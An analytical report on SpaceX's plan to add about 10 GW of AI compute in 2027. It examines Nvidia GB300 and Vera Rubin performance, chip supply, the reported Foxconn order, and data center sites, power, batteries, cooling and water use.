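SemiAnalysis lists 15 petaflops for a GB300 accelerator at 4-bit precision, or 1.08 exaflops for a rack. Hashrate Index lists 3.6 exaflops for a Vera Rubin rack in inference (running a finished model) and 2.5 exaflops in training. Dividing a rack's exaflops by its power, 140 kW for the GB300 and 227 kW for the Vera Rubin, gives its performance per watt.

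| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Power per rack | 140 kW | 227 kW |
| Inference speed per kilowatt | 7.7 petaflops | 15.9 petaflops |
| Training speed per kilowatt | 7.7 petaflops | 11.0 petaflops |
| Accelerators in 13 GW | 6.7 million | 4.1 million |
| Inference speed of 13 GW | 100 zettaflops | 206 zettaflops |
| Training speed of 13 GW | 100 zettaflops | 143 zettaflops |

By these ratings, a Vera Rubin does about twice as much inference per watt as a GB300 and 1.4 times as much training. SpaceX would need about 6.3 GW of Vera Rubins to match the inference speed of 13 GW of GB300s. The comparison applies only to 4-bit numbers. A GB300 drops to 5 petaflops at 8-bit precision and to 2.5 petaflops at 16-bit, which developers have long used for training.

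Nvidia advertises much larger gains. In a datasheet hosted by the hardware supplier PNY, it claims up to ten times as many tokens (words or parts of words that a language model produces) per megawatt. The comparison is with the older GB200, not the GB300, and uses a single model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The datasheet plots output against the speed each user receives, so the advantage depends on how fast responses have to be, and "up to" suggests that tenfold is the best case.

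The Vera Rubin's advantage could plausibly exceed what the arithmetic ratings suggest, because memory speed often limits how fast accelerators produce text. It can read about 22 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 8 for the GB300, but that is only a 1.7-fold improvement per watt. Neither arithmetic nor memory speed comes close to explaining the claimed tenfold gain, so most of it must come from other parts of the system, software or a favorable choice of test.

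Nvidia claims that training on Vera Rubin takes a quarter as many accelerators as training on Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. Each Vera Rubin needs about 1.6 times as much power as a GB300, so the gain per watt would be about 2.5-fold if the claim held against the GB300. But the datasheet's comparison is again with the GB200, which needs less power than a GB300, so the true gain per watt is smaller.

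SpaceX's existing sites already differ in this way. Epoch AI measures computing in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 accelerators that would provide the same performance. It estimates that Colossus 1, which has mostly older hardware, provides 276,000 H100-equivalents on 340 megawatts, or about 810 per megawatt. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI (2026) projects 1.82 million on 1,531 megawatts once the third building is complete, or about 1,190 per megawatt, nearly 50% more than Colossus 1.

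Vera Rubins would widen the difference. If SpaceX started 2027 with 3 GW of GB300s and added 10 GW of Vera Rubins, its power would grow a little over fourfold and its rated inference speed almost eightfold.

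## Whether Nvidia can supply the chips

At 200,000 a month, SpaceX would need about 600,000 GB300s for the last three months of 2026, if October is included. Keeping that pace through 2027 would take another 2.4 million accelerators, mostly Vera Rubins. The best-known evidence that SpaceX has ordered close to that many is a newspaper report that Musk denied.

### The reported $52 billion order

In July 2026 the Economic Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that SpaceX was buying more than 13,000 racks of GB300s from the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. At an estimated $4 million each, 13,000 racks would total $52 billion, according to 张's article *鸿海首度拿下SpaceX AI服务器代工订单，规模达520亿美元* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Foxconn does not comment on individual customers. The claim comes from the newspaper, which relied partly on unnamed sources, and not from a filing by either company.

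Musk called the report "fake news" on X on July 20 (Hsiao, 2026, *Musk brands US$52 billion SpaceX-Foxconn Nvidia server order 'fake news'*). He may have meant the whole order, or only its size or Foxconn's part in it. *SpaceX Orders $52B in Nvidia GB300 GPUs*, a post by the Tesla accessories seller Basenor, says Musk acknowledged the order. Its only listed source is an X post from July 20, so the writer probably mistook Musk's comment on the report for a confirmation.

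At 72 accelerators to a rack, 13,000 racks hold 936,000 GB300s, at about $55,600 each. That would cover a little under five months at the pledged pace. If deliveries had started in October, they would end in late February 2027.

The reported delivery schedule is slower than the pledge. Foxconn was to ship racks holding 936,000 accelerators between the second half of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027, an average of 104,000 a month over nine months. SpaceX could still reach 200,000 a month if most of the racks arrived late in that period, or if Dell and Supermicro, which 张 lists as SpaceX's existing server suppliers, provided the rest.

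Even if the Foxconn report is wrong, SpaceX must have bought GB300s on a similar scale from someone. Under Musk's September schedule, 660,000 were to start up by late December, and at $55,600 each they would cost about $37 billion. A company could not plan to switch on that many within three months unless it had already ordered most of them.

The evidence for 2027 is much weaker. SemiAnalysis heard in June of an order for 5 to 10 GW, but it did not identify a contract, and the reported Foxconn order includes no Vera Rubins.

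### Musk's "understanding" with Nvidia

Musk told analysts in August that SpaceX would receive "a very significant percentage" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. He called this "our understanding with Nvidia," according to Fortune, and gave no number. That could mean anything from a signed supply agreement to a conversation between the two chief executives. On the same call, he committed SpaceX to Nvidia alone and said SpaceX valued the two companies' "close cooperation," as quoted in Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*.

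Nvidia does not appear to have confirmed any allocation to SpaceX. When it published results on November 17, it named CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius as cloud companies with Vera Rubin racks, but not SpaceX. Nvidia was giving examples, so SpaceX may have some too, but a customer due to receive a large share of the next year's output would have been an obvious example.

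Nvidia and SpaceX are also working together on a computer for SpaceX's planned AI satellites. *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* (Leong, 2026) describes that partnership, which concerns the satellite's design and gives SpaceX no stated claim on chips for Memphis.

Nvidia has also changed leaders since Musk spoke. On November 12 it announced that Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, had resigned. Chief financial officer Colette Kress is running the company for now. If the understanding was personal, between Musk and Huang, Nvidia may now be less likely to honor it, though a written agreement would be unaffected. Kress told investors that customers and suppliers fully supported the company, and Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, concluded that Nvidia could carry out its existing plans without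 him.

### SpaceX's share of Nvidia's output

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers. It did not publish how many accelerators it shipped or their average price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Outsiders therefore have to estimate its output by dividing revenue by an assumed price.

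The Foxconn report's figure of $4 million a rack is a starting point, but it could be too high or too low. Part of that money would go to Foxconn and other suppliers, so Nvidia earns less than $4 million on a GB300 rack, while Vera Rubin racks probably cost more. The table therefore uses three prices. Its last column uses the $20 billion that Vera Rubin brought in during its first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

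| Nvidia's revenue per rack | All accelerators per month | 200,000 as a share | Vera Rubins per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 861,000 | 23% | 160,000 |
| $4 million | 646,000 | 31% | 120,000 |
| $5 million | 516,000 | 39% | 96,000 |

SpaceX's pledged pace is thus between a quarter and two-fifths of what Nvidia was shipping in the autumn. The true share is probably a little higher at any given price, because the calculation counts all data center revenue as rack sales, although some of it comes from networking equipment sold separately.

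The Vera Rubin column is worse for SpaceX. At all three prices, Nvidia's total Vera Rubin output from August to October was below 200,000 a month. Production was only starting, so the rate at the end of October was presumably well above the quarter's average. That rate will still have to grow several times over before SpaceX can take 200,000 a month and leave a reasonable number for Nvidia's other customers.

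Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, which ends in January, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing. That is 12% more than the previous quarter, but revenue per week would rise by only about 4% because the current quarter has an extra week. At $4 million a rack, the 600,000 GB300s needed for three months of installations would cost $33 billion, about a quarter of the revenue Nvidia expects in the period.

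Cape Fear Advisors estimated on October 21 that SpaceX's 2027 chip purchases would equal 29% to 58% of Nvidia's revenue run rate, meaning its recent revenue scaled up to a year. Nvidia's largest direct customer accounts for 16% of its revenue. If the estimate was based on the latest quarter Nvidia had reported by then, which ended in July with revenue of $96.2 billion, SpaceX would spend roughly $110 billion to $220 billion. That would be 24% to 48% of the run rate after Nvidia's November results.

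Using a 2026 run rate also overstates SpaceX's share of Nvidia's revenue, because Nvidia expects that revenue to be much higher in 2027. According to Kerravala, management raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 (early 2027 to early 2028) from 70% to roughly 75%. Revenue for the last three quarters of fiscal 2027, including the forecast one, adds up to $342 billion. If revenue rose steadily, the first quarter's was between $57 billion and $96 billion. Growth of 75% would then bring Nvidia's fiscal 2028 revenue to about $700 billion to $770 billion, and SpaceX's purchases would be 15% to 32% of that.

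Pricing the chips directly gives a similar estimate. At $4 million a rack, 2.4 million accelerators would cost $133 billion, or 17% to 19% of Nvidia's fiscal 2028 revenue. If a Vera Rubin rack costs $6 million, the share rises to 26% to 29%.

Nvidia's largest direct customer, at 16%, may be a manufacturer like Foxconn that builds the chips into servers and sells them to several cloud companies. A better comparison is Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies, which it calls hyperscale customers. They spent $60.1 billion in the quarter, or about $12 billion each if five companies split it evenly. SpaceX has far less revenue than those companies, but its pledged pace would cost $33 billion a quarter.

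### What limits Nvidia's output

Nvidia designs its accelerators but relies on other companies to make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the processor dies, then mounts them beside their memory on a base with extremely fine wiring, so that data can move between the two fast enough. Ordinary chip packaging plants lack the equipment for this step, called advanced packaging, and new lines take a long time to build.

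High-bandwidth memory is also hard to make. It consists of stacked memory chips with connections running vertically through them, and one bad chip can ruin a stack. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make it in large quantities, and they also supply Nvidia's competitors.

Finished accelerators go to companies such as Foxconn, which assemble the racks, connect the cooling and test the system. Foxconn's chairman expected its rack shipments to rise every quarter in 2026 and its share of the world's AI servers to pass 40%, according to 张. A shortage at any of these stages delays the rest, because SpaceX cannot use an accelerator without memory or a rack without switches.

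On a call in November 2025, an analyst asked Huang whether power, financing, memory or chip manufacturing was the biggest bottleneck. Huang replied, without ranking them, that all were constraints at Nvidia's scale and that planning could solve them, according to a summary of the call by VectorShift, a software company.

More recent evidence suggests that memory may limit supply. Blackwood listed memory costs among the open questions for Nvidia's customers and investors, and Shilov reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter. Either scarce components or the cost of starting up a new product could explain the drop.

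Nvidia has responded by reserving supply far ahead, raising its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. At a gross margin of 71% to 72%, fiscal 2028 revenue of $700 billion to $770 billion would mean production costs of roughly $195 billion to $225 billion, so the commitments would cover nearly two years at that level. But Kress said the supply agreements run to the end of the decade, and a commitment to buy memory does not guarantee that a factory will produce it on time.

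### What a late Vera Rubin would cost

Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin racks in the quarter that ended in October and called the increase in production the fastest in its history. According to Kerravala, the largest cloud companies got the new systems into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for the Grace Blackwell generation. That is encouraging for SpaceX, which has to install nearly 2,800 racks a month. Nvidia plans to follow with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and the Feynman generation in 2028.

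The main risk now is that SpaceX receives its share late. To complete Musk's cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubins by the end of the second quarter, SpaceX would need an average of 73,000 a month from January. At the prices in the table above, that is 46% to 76% of Nvidia's average monthly output of Vera Rubins between August and October. This is feasible if production grows quickly, but SpaceX could not wait long behind other customers.

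A delay of one quarter pushes the last three months of planned installations into 2028, so the effect on the 2027 total depends on how many accelerators SpaceX planned to install in those months.

| Plan for 2027 | Added if on time | Added if everything is a quarter late |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 Vera Rubins a month | 7.6 to 8.6 GW | 5.7 to 6.5 GW |
| Musk's 10 GW, spread evenly | 10 GW | 7.5 GW |
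| Musk's 10 GW, rising by quarter (1, 2, 3 and 4 GW) | 10 GW | 6 GW |

A rising schedule is the most realistic of the three, since SpaceX would have to start at about 1 GW a quarter even if it met its target for the end of 2026. Under that schedule, its total would grow from 3 GW to about 9 GW by the end of 2027, instead of 13 GW.

SpaceX could reduce the loss by installing GB300s while it waited. At 200,000 a month, three months of GB300s would add about 1.1 GW, so the first plan in the table would lose 0.8 to 1.0 GW instead of roughly 2 GW. Getting that many GB300s would be difficult. If the Foxconn order exists and also supplies the 660,000 GB300s in Musk's schedule for 2026, only about 276,000 would be left for early 2027, less than half of the 600,000 needed for three months. Meanwhile, Nvidia and its suppliers will be moving production to the newer model.

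### Chips or electricity

Musk expects power and cooling to hold the industry back more than chip supply, leaving about 15 GW of 2027 chips idle. If he is right, some of Nvidia's other customers may postpone deliveries, and SpaceX could take those chips. Nvidia also has a reason to favor buyers with powered buildings, because a customer whose last shipment is still in a warehouse is unlikely to order another.

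Some of the competing demand is also going to other companies' chips, which leaves less for Nvidia to supply. The Decoder listed up to 5 GW of Amazon's own chips and about 3.5 GW of Google's among Anthropic's plans, and 6 GW of AMD accelerators among OpenAI's. SpaceX has given up the option of using other suppliers by committing to Nvidia alone.

OpenAI has also announced at least 10 GW of Nvidia capacity, as much as Musk wants to add in 2027, although probably over a longer period. Hyperscale customers already account for 56% of Nvidia's data center revenue. The other $47.5 billion a quarter comes from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. If SpaceX belongs to this group, buying chips at the pledged pace would cost it 70% of what the whole group now spends. To meet the pledge, Nvidia would have to increase its output a great deal or supply less to other customers.

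Musk is probably right about the rest of 2026. The GB300 has been in production for some time, Colossus 2 already had 440,000 of them in September, and SpaceX's schedule for switching on the next batches suggests it had secured them. His argument is weaker for the first half of 2027, when he needs a new product, and Nvidia was making fewer than 200,000 of those a month for all its customers. A chip shortage could delay SpaceX then even if every building had electricity.

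## Sites, electricity and cooling

To add 10 GW of compute in 2027, SpaceX would have to build almost six times the capacity it had in September 2026. Within about a year, the company will have to open sites beyond the Memphis area, each with its own electricity and cooling.

### Where the accelerators could go

The table lists the sites that were publicly known by early December. The Memphis figures are IT power, while those for Starbase and Arizona are facility power, which includes cooling. A reasonable allowance for cooling and other overhead is 20 percent of IT power, so 1.2 GW of facility power supports about 1 GW of compute.

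| Site | Capacity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 340 MW | Running |
| Colossus 2, Memphis and Southaven | 946 MW in August; 1,531 MW projected for early 2027 | Running and expanding |
| "Gun Range," Southaven | No published figure | City approved the design in September |
| Starbase, Texas | 750 MW from turbines, about 4.3 GW from fuel cells | State has permitted the turbines; fuel cell application pending |
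| Colossus 3, Arizona | Up to 6 GW | County commission votes on December 9 |
| Terafab, Texas | No published figure for a data center | Chip plant planned; data center unconfirmed |

The estimates for the two running sites come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2*. Epoch AI works partly from satellite images of the cooling equipment outside the buildings. The two estimates total about 1.3 GW, slightly below the 1.4 GW of nameplate compute that SpaceX reported for the end of June.

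The newest large building at Colossus 2, nicknamed MiniHard, was Musk's first data center built on empty land, since the earlier ones were conversions. Its walls started going up in March 2026, and Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, expected it to reach 450 to 500 MW about five months later. If that figure is IT power, MiniHard can hold roughly 240,000 to 260,000 GB300s. SpaceX would need another building of that size every five or six weeks to keep up the pledged pace, and every three or four weeks once it switches to Vera Rubins.

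SemiAnalysis expects construction to take about four months at Gun Range, its name for a newly bought plot just south of the state line. The plot is almost certainly the 51-acre police and fire training ground described in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026). (SpaceXAI is SpaceX's AI business.) Southaven's aldermen approved a building of roughly 660,000 square feet there on September 1. If the building uses as much power per square foot as SpaceX plans for Arizona, it would draw about 0.9 GW, including cooling.

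SpaceX plans a power plant and data center on 444 acres near Starbase, the small city around its launch site in South Texas. On November 16 the state permitted 35 gas turbines there that would produce 750 MW in total, according to Occhino (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers*. That much power would run almost 200,000 Vera Rubins, about the number of accelerators Musk pledged to install each month.

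Most of Starbase's electricity would come from fuel cells, which produce it from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning the gas. *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (Walton, 2026) reports that SpaceX has applied to install about 4 GW of Bloom Energy fuel cells, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation in Texas* (2026) gives the figure as 4.3 GW. The fuel cells could run about 1.1 million Vera Rubins, or nearly six months of installations at 200,000 a month.

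The Arizona campus is the largest and least certain site. SpaceX has applied to build up to nine data centers there in four stages, according to ServerNews' *6 ГВт для ИИ в аризонских пустынях* (2026). If the stages are equal, each would hold about 400,000 Vera Rubins. The campus's full 6 GW is nearly two-thirds of the record peak demand of Arizona Public Service, a utility with about 1.5 million customers. SpaceX says the nearby Apache Generating Station would grow from about 1 GW to more than 6 GW to supply the campus.

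That expansion seems unlikely to be finished in 2027. The radio station KJZZ reported that gas turbines would supply the campus until the local cooperative had enough generation, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). SpaceX does not appear to have confirmed this. Musk named the campus Colossus 3 on November 27, and older articles may use that name for something else. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from June, places Grok 5's training at "Colossus 2 and 3," which can't refer to the Arizona campus because SpaceX had not yet built it.

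Terafab is a planned chip factory of 100 million square feet in Grimes County, near Houston. According to Freedman's *Power 'quality' is why SpaceX's Terafab is going with on-site gas* (2026), it would have its own gas plant and batteries. SemiAnalysis thinks SpaceX will probably add a data center for outside customers, citing a recording of company representatives talking to county officials. This is weak evidence that the site will have any data center capacity in 2027.

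If the Memphis area reaches the 3 GW that Musk forecast for the end of 2026, and Starbase and Arizona are both complete a year later, the three would total about 12.2 GW. Starbase would contribute about 4.2 GW of compute and Arizona 5 GW. Gun Range might bring the total to 13 GW if the 3 GW doesn't already include it. Without Arizona, the total would be about 7 to 8 GW. Musk's forecast therefore requires SpaceX either to finish all of these sites by the end of 2027 or to have others it hasn't announced.

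### What SemiAnalysis counted

Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote on November 3 that SpaceX had 3.6 GW under construction and that they had identified more than 9 GW of capacity in all. They regard the 13 GW forecast as possible. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* summarized their view by calling the forecast doable "if the stars align."

SemiAnalysis tracks construction using satellite and aerial images, local government filings and information from suppliers. These sources can reveal a project early. On September 14, before any of the data halls had walls, it told clients about more than 2 GW of new sites at Colossus 2 and Starbase. It sells the site-by-site list to subscribers, so the public has only the totals.

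The 3.6 GW figure is the more reliable one because buildings under construction can be photographed. SpaceX needs some of that capacity to get from 1.7 GW in September to between 2.5 and 3 GW at the end of the year. That leaves about 2.3 to 2.8 GW for 2027, a quarter of what Musk wants to add. The forecast could still hold, since a building that takes five months could be started as late as July and still count.

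"Identified" is a much looser category, since a site can have land and a likely layout but no permit or power supply. SemiAnalysis estimates that SpaceX has lined up more than 8 GW of power for more than 9 GW of data centers, and that it often finds the electricity for a site after construction has begun. In an earlier article on Colossus 2, SemiAnalysis also noted that a data center's GPUs become operational later than the data center itself.

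Even if every identified site delivers its full capacity, the total falls short of 13 GW. Adding 9 GW to September's 1.7 GW gives 10.7 GW, or less if the 9 GW includes capacity that was already running. SemiAnalysis published its count nine days before SpaceX formally announced the Arizona campus, so the count may omit some or all of that site.

### How the Memphis complex gets its electricity

A data center normally buys electricity from a utility and waits for the utility to extend its network. xAI instead built its own power plant in Mississippi, about a kilometer from the Tennessee border. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have wanted faster approval, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that it wanted to avoid permitting.

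The plant is in Southaven, on a former Duke Energy site. Each turbine compresses air, burns natural gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin blades that turn a generator. Transformers raise the voltage to reduce energy losses on the way to the data centers, and others lower it again before the power reaches the racks.

SemiAnalysis counted 27 turbines there in February 2026, with a capacity of about 495 MW, and 69 in July, with more than 1.2 GW. Many are mobile units that arrive on trucks. They are smaller than the turbines in a utility's power station but much quicker to install.

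SpaceX is also building a permanent 1.2 GW plant on the site. Mississippi has upheld an air permit for 41 turbines with that total capacity, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). This is unlikely to be the 1.2 GW plant SemiAnalysis saw in July, and the two are also unlikely to add up to 2.4 GW. The 41 permitted turbines average 29 MW each, while the 69 in July averaged about 18 MW. If all 41 had been there in July, they would have accounted for nearly all of the 1.2 GW, leaving almost nothing for the other 28.

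So at least part of the permanent plant was probably still to come. Morales also described it as under construction in late September. SpaceX has agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027. Until then, it may be able to have well over 1.2 GW by running temporary and permanent machines together. Afterward, the permanent plant will mostly replace capacity SpaceX already uses.

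The grid supplies much less. Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city utility, was providing less than 160 MW to SpaceX's two Memphis campuses combined. In August the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal company that generates most of the region's electricity, approved a direct supply of more than 100 MW to the SpaceX affiliate that owns Colossus 2.

Musk wrote on November 29 that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA at 500 kilovolts, which would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power." This is the most important recent development for the Memphis sites, but Voltgrid News found no confirmation from TVA of the connection, its size or a date. The August approval was for "more than 100 MW," which sets no upper limit and so doesn't contradict him. SpaceX is responsible for building the lines and transformers, so it doesn't have to wait for TVA to build them.

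The last part of the supply is a set of Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers. A July satellite image showed 720 of them, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. At roughly 4 megawatt-hours each, they would store about 2.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh). By November, SemiAnalysis estimated that the batteries being installed at Colossus 2 would store 5.9 GWh, enough to replace the output of a 1.2 GW plant for almost five hours.

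### Why AI loads swing, and what batteries do about it

When a company trains a large model, tens of thousands of accelerators work in step. Each processes its share of the data, then they exchange results before starting the next round. They draw close to full power while calculating and less while waiting for the exchange. Because they do this together, the whole building's power demand rises and falls, sometimes within a second. If the training run crashes, nearly all of the demand disappears at once.

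Meta's engineers reported that power draw swung by tens of megawatts when they trained their Llama models. According to SemiAnalysis, they added a software setting, "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup", that keeps the draw steady by giving idle accelerators meaningless calculations. At a gigawatt-scale site, the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

A swing like this is harder to manage off the grid. When demand drops suddenly, a turbine briefly receives more energy than the load takes away, so it speeds up and the frequency of the electricity rises. A regional grid spreads the disturbance across hundreds of generators, but an isolated plant has only its own, which may shut down to prevent damage if the frequency moves too far.

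A block of 220,000 GB300s draws about 420 MW. If demand fell by 30 percent while the chips exchanged results, the plant would lose 125 MW of load, as much as seven of the Southaven turbines produce. Batteries can absorb that power in a fraction of a second and return it when the calculations resume, so the load on the turbines stays almost constant. Power demand is usually steadier when a finished model is serving many users, because their requests arrive at different times.

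Smoothing takes a lot of power but very little stored energy. A 125 MW dip lasting two seconds involves about 70 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric car's battery holds. SpaceX would not need 5.9 GWh for that, so most of the storage must be there to keep the site running when turbines fail or need maintenance, and to cover longer peaks. Other off-grid projects also combine gas and batteries. A planned data center in West Texas would have 1.8 GW of batteries for 7.65 GW of gas generation, according to Fortune (2026).

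### A possible shortfall at Colossus 2

Epoch AI projects that in early 2027 Colossus 2 will need over 300 MW more than the 1.2 GW gas plant can supply, not counting power for cooling.

| | August 2026 | Early 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 946 MW | 1,531 MW |
| With 20 percent for cooling and other overhead | 1,135 MW | 1,837 MW |
| Southaven gas plant | 1,200 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Surplus or shortfall, IT power only | 254 MW surplus | 331 MW shortfall |
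| Surplus or shortfall, with overhead | 65 MW surplus | 637 MW shortfall |

The city utility could cover at most 160 MW of this, and Colossus 1 uses some of that supply. Batteries can't close the gap either, because they only store electricity that something else has generated. A constant shortfall of 331 MW would drain 5.9 GWh of batteries in 18 hours.

The true gap may be smaller. Accelerators seldom all run at full load at once, so actual demand is usually below the rated figure. SpaceX can also keep its temporary turbines until July. However, an off-grid plant needs some spare machines, so it can't safely supply its full 1.2 GW around the clock.

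If the TVA connection delivers another gigawatt, as Musk says it will, it would cover the 637 MW and leave about 360 MW. That would power about 160,000 more GB300s, less than one month of installations at the pledged pace.

Musk's forecast requires more electricity than Epoch AI's projection. If SpaceX has 2.5 to 3 GW at the end of 2026, roughly 2.2 to 2.7 GW of it must be outside Colossus 1, at Colossus 2 and its neighbors. Including cooling, those sites would need 2.6 to 3.2 GW of electricity. The 1.2 GW of gas and almost 1 GW from TVA would supply 2.2 GW at most. To have everything online by New Year, SpaceX would need both the TVA link and well over 1.2 GW of turbines. It could still report the nameplate figure without them, since that figure includes accelerators that have no power.

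### Turbines and transformers

Utilities that order large gas turbines often wait several years for delivery, and large high-voltage transformers commonly take two years or more. Very little equipment bought through ordinary orders in late 2026 would reach SpaceX in time for the 2027 target. The company has avoided the longest waits by using many small turbines, some of them mobile, and is now turning to fuel cells.

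The pledge requires far more of this equipment than SpaceX has installed so far. A month's worth of GB300s needs about 0.46 GW of electricity including cooling, or about 25 turbines of the average size at Southaven in July. Between February and July, SpaceX added about eight turbines a month there, or 0.14 GW a month, which is less than a third of the rate needed. Musk's 10 GW would require an average of 1 GW of new electricity every month of 2027, about seven times the Southaven rate.

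Many small turbines are adapted from jet engines, which aircraft makers and airlines also want. An article reposted alongside Freedman's says data center demand has led to shortages of these engines, on top of existing shortages in aviation. It also reports Musk's plan to have SpaceX cast its own turbine blades and the fixed vanes that direct gas onto them.

Turbine blades are a bottleneck. Those nearest the flame sit in gas hot enough to melt them, so foundries cast them from special nickel alloys with tiny air passages inside, and few companies can do this well. SpaceX has relevant experience because its rocket engines also contain turbines. But it would have to set up production, show that its blades last for thousands of hours and get them into complete machines. This probably won't add much to its electricity supply before the end of 2027.

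Moving the temporary turbines would help sooner. SpaceX must remove them from Southaven by July, and the Texas permit covers 35 mobile units like those at Colossus 1 and 2, according to *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026). SemiAnalysis also says SpaceX plans to relocate mobile turbines. Moving a turbine from Mississippi to Texas doesn't increase total capacity, even though the turbine is counted at both sites.

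Transformers matter most for the TVA connection. To carry a gigawatt, a 500-kilovolt line needs a current of about 1,150 amps in each of its three conductors, while a 161-kilovolt line needs about 3,600. A data center can't use power at 500 kilovolts until a very large transformer lowers the voltage. If Musk's connection is actually close to completion, SpaceX must have secured that transformer some time ago.

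### From the chip to the outdoor air

Almost all the electricity an accelerator uses becomes heat. In a GB300 rack, liquid coolant flows through narrow channels in a metal plate on each accelerator. The warm coolant leaves the rack and passes through a heat exchanger, which transfers its heat to a second loop of water. Keeping the loops separate protects the narrow channels from dirt in the building's water. Fans remove the smaller share of heat that comes from parts without plates.

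Pumps send the water outdoors, where there are three main ways to cool it. A dry cooler blows air over pipes carrying the water. It is cheap to run but can't cool the water below the temperature of the air. A chiller can, because it uses a refrigeration cycle like an air conditioner's, but it needs much more electricity. A cooling tower evaporates some of the water to cool the rest.

The amount of water in circulation follows from a simple formula:

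heat = flow × heat capacity of water × temperature rise

A kilogram of water absorbs about 4.19 kilojoules for each degree Celsius it warms, and a megawatt is 1,000 kilojoules a second. If the water warms by 10 degrees, removing 1 MW of heat takes 1,000 ÷ (4.19 × 10), or about 24 kilograms (24 liters) of water a second.

| | Heat | Water flow with a 10-degree rise |
|---|---|---|
| One GB300 rack | 137 kW | 3.3 liters a second |
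| 200,000 GB300s | 380 MW | 9,100 liters a second |
| 200,000 Vera Rubins | 630 MW | 15,000 liters a second |

Cooling each month's GB300 installations would need pumps and pipes that could fill an Olympic swimming pool in under five minutes. The water recirculates, so this flow is not the amount consumed. Letting the water warm by 20 degrees would halve the flow.

Cooling also uses electricity that could run accelerators. Chillers that use 1 unit of electricity to move 4 units of heat would need 95 MW for a month's worth of GB300s, enough to run another 50,000 of them. SpaceX can avoid much of this electricity use if the racks can be cooled with warm water. Nvidia designed Vera Rubin racks to run on water at up to 45°C, so dry coolers alone could be enough for most of the year, even in hot places.

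Hot afternoons are the hardest time for an off-grid site that depends on chillers. Chillers use more electricity when the outdoor air is hot, while gas turbines produce less, because hot air is thinner and they take in less of it. A site that has just enough power in January could run short in July, which is also SpaceX's deadline for removing its temporary turbines from Southaven.

### Water use

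A data center's water consumption depends mainly on how much of its heat it removes by evaporation. Each liter of water that evaporates carries away about 2.4 megajoules. If cooling towers removed all the heat from 200,000 GB300s, they would evaporate about 13.5 million liters a day, or 3.6 million gallons. In practice, the towers would need somewhat more water, because operators regularly drain some to stop minerals building up.

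Memphis draws its drinking water from an aquifer, and xAI has promoted a water recycling plant as a way to draw less from it, according to Basenor's *xAI Building 1.2GW Power Plant to Run Its AI Supercomputer*. Using treated wastewater leaves more drinking water for the city, though the cooling towers still evaporate as much water.

In Arizona, the choice of cooling could decide whether the project is workable. The site is in a desert, and cooling 6 GW entirely by evaporation would take more than 200 million liters of water a day. SpaceX says it will use dry cooling and treated wastewater there to avoid pumping groundwater from the Willcox Basin, according to Voltgrid News. Dry cooling solves most of the water problem, but its fans, and any chillers needed on the hottest days, slightly increase the electricity load.

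### Why Musk wants 20 GW of power and cooling

Musk plans twice as much new power and cooling as new compute for 2027. One reason is that in August he assumed about a quarter of the projects would run late. The other, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*, is that accelerators cost far more than the infrastructure around them. Leaving accelerators idle for lack of a building would therefore waste more money than leaving a building empty until they arrive.

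The 20 GW is less excessive than it looks. If Musk meant facility power, it supports 12.5 GW of compute after those delays and 20 percent for overhead. That would be slightly too little for a total of 13 GW, but the October plan adds the 20 GW to what SpaceX already has. Adding 10 GW of compute takes about 12 GW of facility power, so 40 percent of the projects could be late without delaying any accelerators.

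Building the infrastructure before the accelerators arrive is a sensible bet because it costs less than they do. If a gigawatt of accelerators costs three times as much as the building, power and cooling for it, leaving the infrastructure empty for three months ties up a third as much money as leaving the accelerators in boxes for the same time. Accelerators also lose value faster than turbines and transformers, which can work for decades.

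The case against is that so much idle equipment is still very expensive. If every project finished on time and SpaceX added 10 GW of accelerators, about 8 GW of power and cooling would be unused, equivalent to more than six plants the size of the one in Southaven. A three-month delay in Nvidia's Vera Rubin could cut the compute SpaceX adds to about 6 GW, leaving almost 13 GW of infrastructure idle. Some of the turbines could be moved or sold, but buildings and pipelines could not.

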